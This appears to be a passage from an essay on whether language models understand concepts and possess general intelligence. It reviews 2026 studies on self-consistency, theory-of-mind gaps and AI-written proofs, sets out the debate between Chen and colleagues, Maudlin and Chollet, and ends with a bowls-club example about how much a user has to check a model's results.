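Nobody seems to have rerun either test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with themselves about 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The 2025 test averaged 0.22 on the reverse scale, where these scores would be 0.11 and 0.33. Models were still contradicting themselves, but the two studies used different concepts and mostly different models, so the scores don't rule out improvement.

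In the same paper, the models that agreed with themselves more often on medical cases were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. This is a reason not to equate self-agreement with understanding, since a model can apply a wrong idea consistently.

Other work from 2026 distinguishes knowing something from applying it. *KLEAR* (2026) gave eight models Korean questions that required the same knowledge but were increasingly demanding in how it had to be applied. Even when the researchers supplied the knowledge, the models got only 62.7% to 94.3% of the most demanding questions right. Adding statements about how to apply it raised every model's score, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but missed gaps in incomplete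 definitions and rejected some correct ones.

### Lapses and missing abilities

People also fail to use concepts they can define. Someone can explain the sunk cost fallacy and then sit through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. The 40% figure has no human baseline, so it doesn't show that models do this more often than people. The failures on the rhyme and the ciphers are harder to explain this way, because their pattern is unlike a person's. A fair test would give the same tasks to people who had passed the definition stage and compare the number and kinds of mistakes they made with the models'.

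Another reply is that a model that fails a task may still have the ability it needs, just as a learner who stalls during a driving test may be able to drive. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for such lapses using short stories about what people know. For example, a shopper might carry a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. The model has to say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and then whether the shopper will pay for it or complain.

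Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about people's states of mind but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%. The model may have scored well below that because it answered as if the person knew what the reader knew. A reminder about the person's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 63.2%. That is only 13 points above chance, so the gain is weak evidence that the model already had the ability and only needed prompting. Solved examples raised this accuracy to 66.0% but reduced its accuracy on a related task, judging people's behaviour, from 26.2% to 14.0%.

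Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what models can do with help. They add that improvement with help doesn't prove a model had the knowledge all along, and that persistent failure doesn't prove the knowledge was absent. Anyone who distinguishes lapses from missing abilities could therefore call every failure a lapse. The distinction is useful only if the help removes an incidental obstacle without supplying the ability itself. A tester could give a model more time to work on a rhyme, for example, but not tell it which words rhyme. The distinction matters less to users, because they don't benefit from an ability that appears only after a reminder they didn't know to give.

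### Problems nobody had solved

A language model can define a term correctly from memory because its training text is full of definitions, but memory can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 are a clear example.

The problem concerns two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, then

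determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both have an enormous number of terms. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but the proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable one, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, so text that merely sounded like a proof would have failed the check.

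Critics had already responded to earlier, smaller results. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that AI models had solved some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Obscurity doesn't explain the VP ≠ VNP result, since that was a central question in its field. The proof may recombine existing techniques, but human mathematicians also build proofs this way, and combining techniques correctly over a long argument requires keeping track of what each one implies. By the standards people apply to mathematicians, this is excellent evidence of understanding the mathematics involved.

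Success in mathematics is weak evidence of everyday breadth. A brilliant mathematician may not be able to settle a family quarrel or plan a kitchen. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because a conjecture states the whole problem, a program can reject bad proofs, and one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail. Someone who asks for a letter to their landlord may leave out a crucial fact, has no program to check the letter, and will probably send the first decent draft.

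Models can also fail in subjects close to those they do well in. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 a statistics contest in which each program it wrote also had to produce ranges that would contain the true answer 95% of the time. One program's ranges came close to 95%, but they were useless because they were on average 75 billion standard deviations wide. The researchers traced the worst errors to conceptual mistakes, such as giving more weight to the observations with the most estimation error. Codex 5.2 is older than the systems that proved VP ≠ VNP and, like the human contestants, it wrote its programs without seeing the data, but a statistician would not normally hand in ranges that wide.

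### Claims that general intelligence has arrived

Some researchers accept the second premise and conclude that current models are already general. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Position* (2026), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved "the most important parts" of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made a fuller case in *Nature* in 2026. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike design, since no person is perfect or masters everything. They proposed three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They held that the best models had reached the first two. For the first, they could cite a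 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human.

Their method is to apply the second premise as a principle. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than by looking inside their heads, and that the same applies to machines.

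In a reply printed on the same page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin denied that following instructions shows broad understanding. He argued that when we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, part of our evidence is knowing that a human brain produced it. Similarly, you can tell at a glance that an apple in a greengrocer's grew on a tree, but not if you know that someone has been making convincing fakes. Maudlin also pointed out that a large enough table of ready-made answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent.

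The table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It doesn't show that they are weak evidence of it, since no such table could exist in practice. Maudlin explains the table by attributing the intelligence to the people who made it, but that can't explain VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had the answer to put in. The point about apples is stronger. The cipher results are a case where knowing how a system had learned let researchers predict failures that its successes would have hidden.

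Quattrociocchi and colleagues add an example in which people and models gave the same answers for different reasons. When models rated the reliability of news sources, they often agreed with people's final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident ratings. This difference would not appear in a comparison of only the cases in which they agreed.

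Part of the dispute is about how to define general intelligence. Chen and colleagues use a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Daniel Story, another Daily Nous reader, objected that this definition refers to humans, yet they later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the verdict on such claims depends on the definition used.

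In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* explains, he regarded a benchmark score as a measure of skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. If two systems both win 90% of their matches at a new game, one after 10 practice matches and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

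Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. The two are equally good at chess, but Chollet wasn't defining skill at chess. It also matters which learning one counts. A model needs far more text than a child to learn a language, but once trained, it may pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

The evidence on this second kind of learning has changed quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues against claims of arrival partly on the grounds that systems in a 2025 competition solved only about a quarter of Chollet-style puzzles. The leading models of late 2026 do far better on such puzzles and on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules are not explained, but they may still have weaknesses. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) found that even frontier reasoning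 models did not fully solve a task that required them to pick up a structure from the prompt and then use it.

### A bowls club's handicap rule

Suppose a bowls club has its own handicap rule. The weaker player starts with half the difference between the players' ratings, rounded down, but only in matches on the club's green. The secretary gives a model the rule and asks it to work out the season's results. The table shows what each side would count as evidence that the model understands the rule, or is intelligent in that side's sense of the word.

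| Who | Evidence they would look for |
|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | That the model had learned from more than text, so that "green" was connected to something outside language |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | That it can explain the rule, apply it to new matches and recognise its own mistakes |
| McCoy and colleagues | That it does as well with this rule as with handicap rules that are common in print |
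| Maudlin | Correct results, and reason to think it reaches them in a way similar enough to ours |
| Chen and colleagues | That it does as well as a competent club member, in this and many other subjects |
| Chollet | That when the club changes the rule, it needs very little practice to apply the new one |

The secretary wants correct results and doesn't need to decide who is right about the word "understanding", but the answer affects how much checking is needed. If the model could only misunderstand the rule in the ways a person might, such as giving the points to the stronger player or forgetting about away matches, checking three well-chosen matches might be enough to rule out every likely mistake.

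If the model's errors follow no such pattern, three correct results are only weak evidence that it is reliable. A model that got one match in 20 wrong at random would still pass that check 86% of the time (0.95³). To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, the secretary would have to check 59 randomly chosen matches and find no mistakes. In a club that plays 60 matches a season, that is almost as much work as doing the scores by hand. Human-like understanding would therefore help users by letting them trust a model after a few checks. They can get some of that benefit without it if the model's errors are rare enough, or if a simple program can do the scoring.

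Whether a model understands may matter more for some requests than for others. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* gives the example of a lonely person whom a model seems to console. The words may help, but the essay argues that a machine can provide language without presence. If the person wants to be understood, even a perfect reply would not be enough unless the model understood them.
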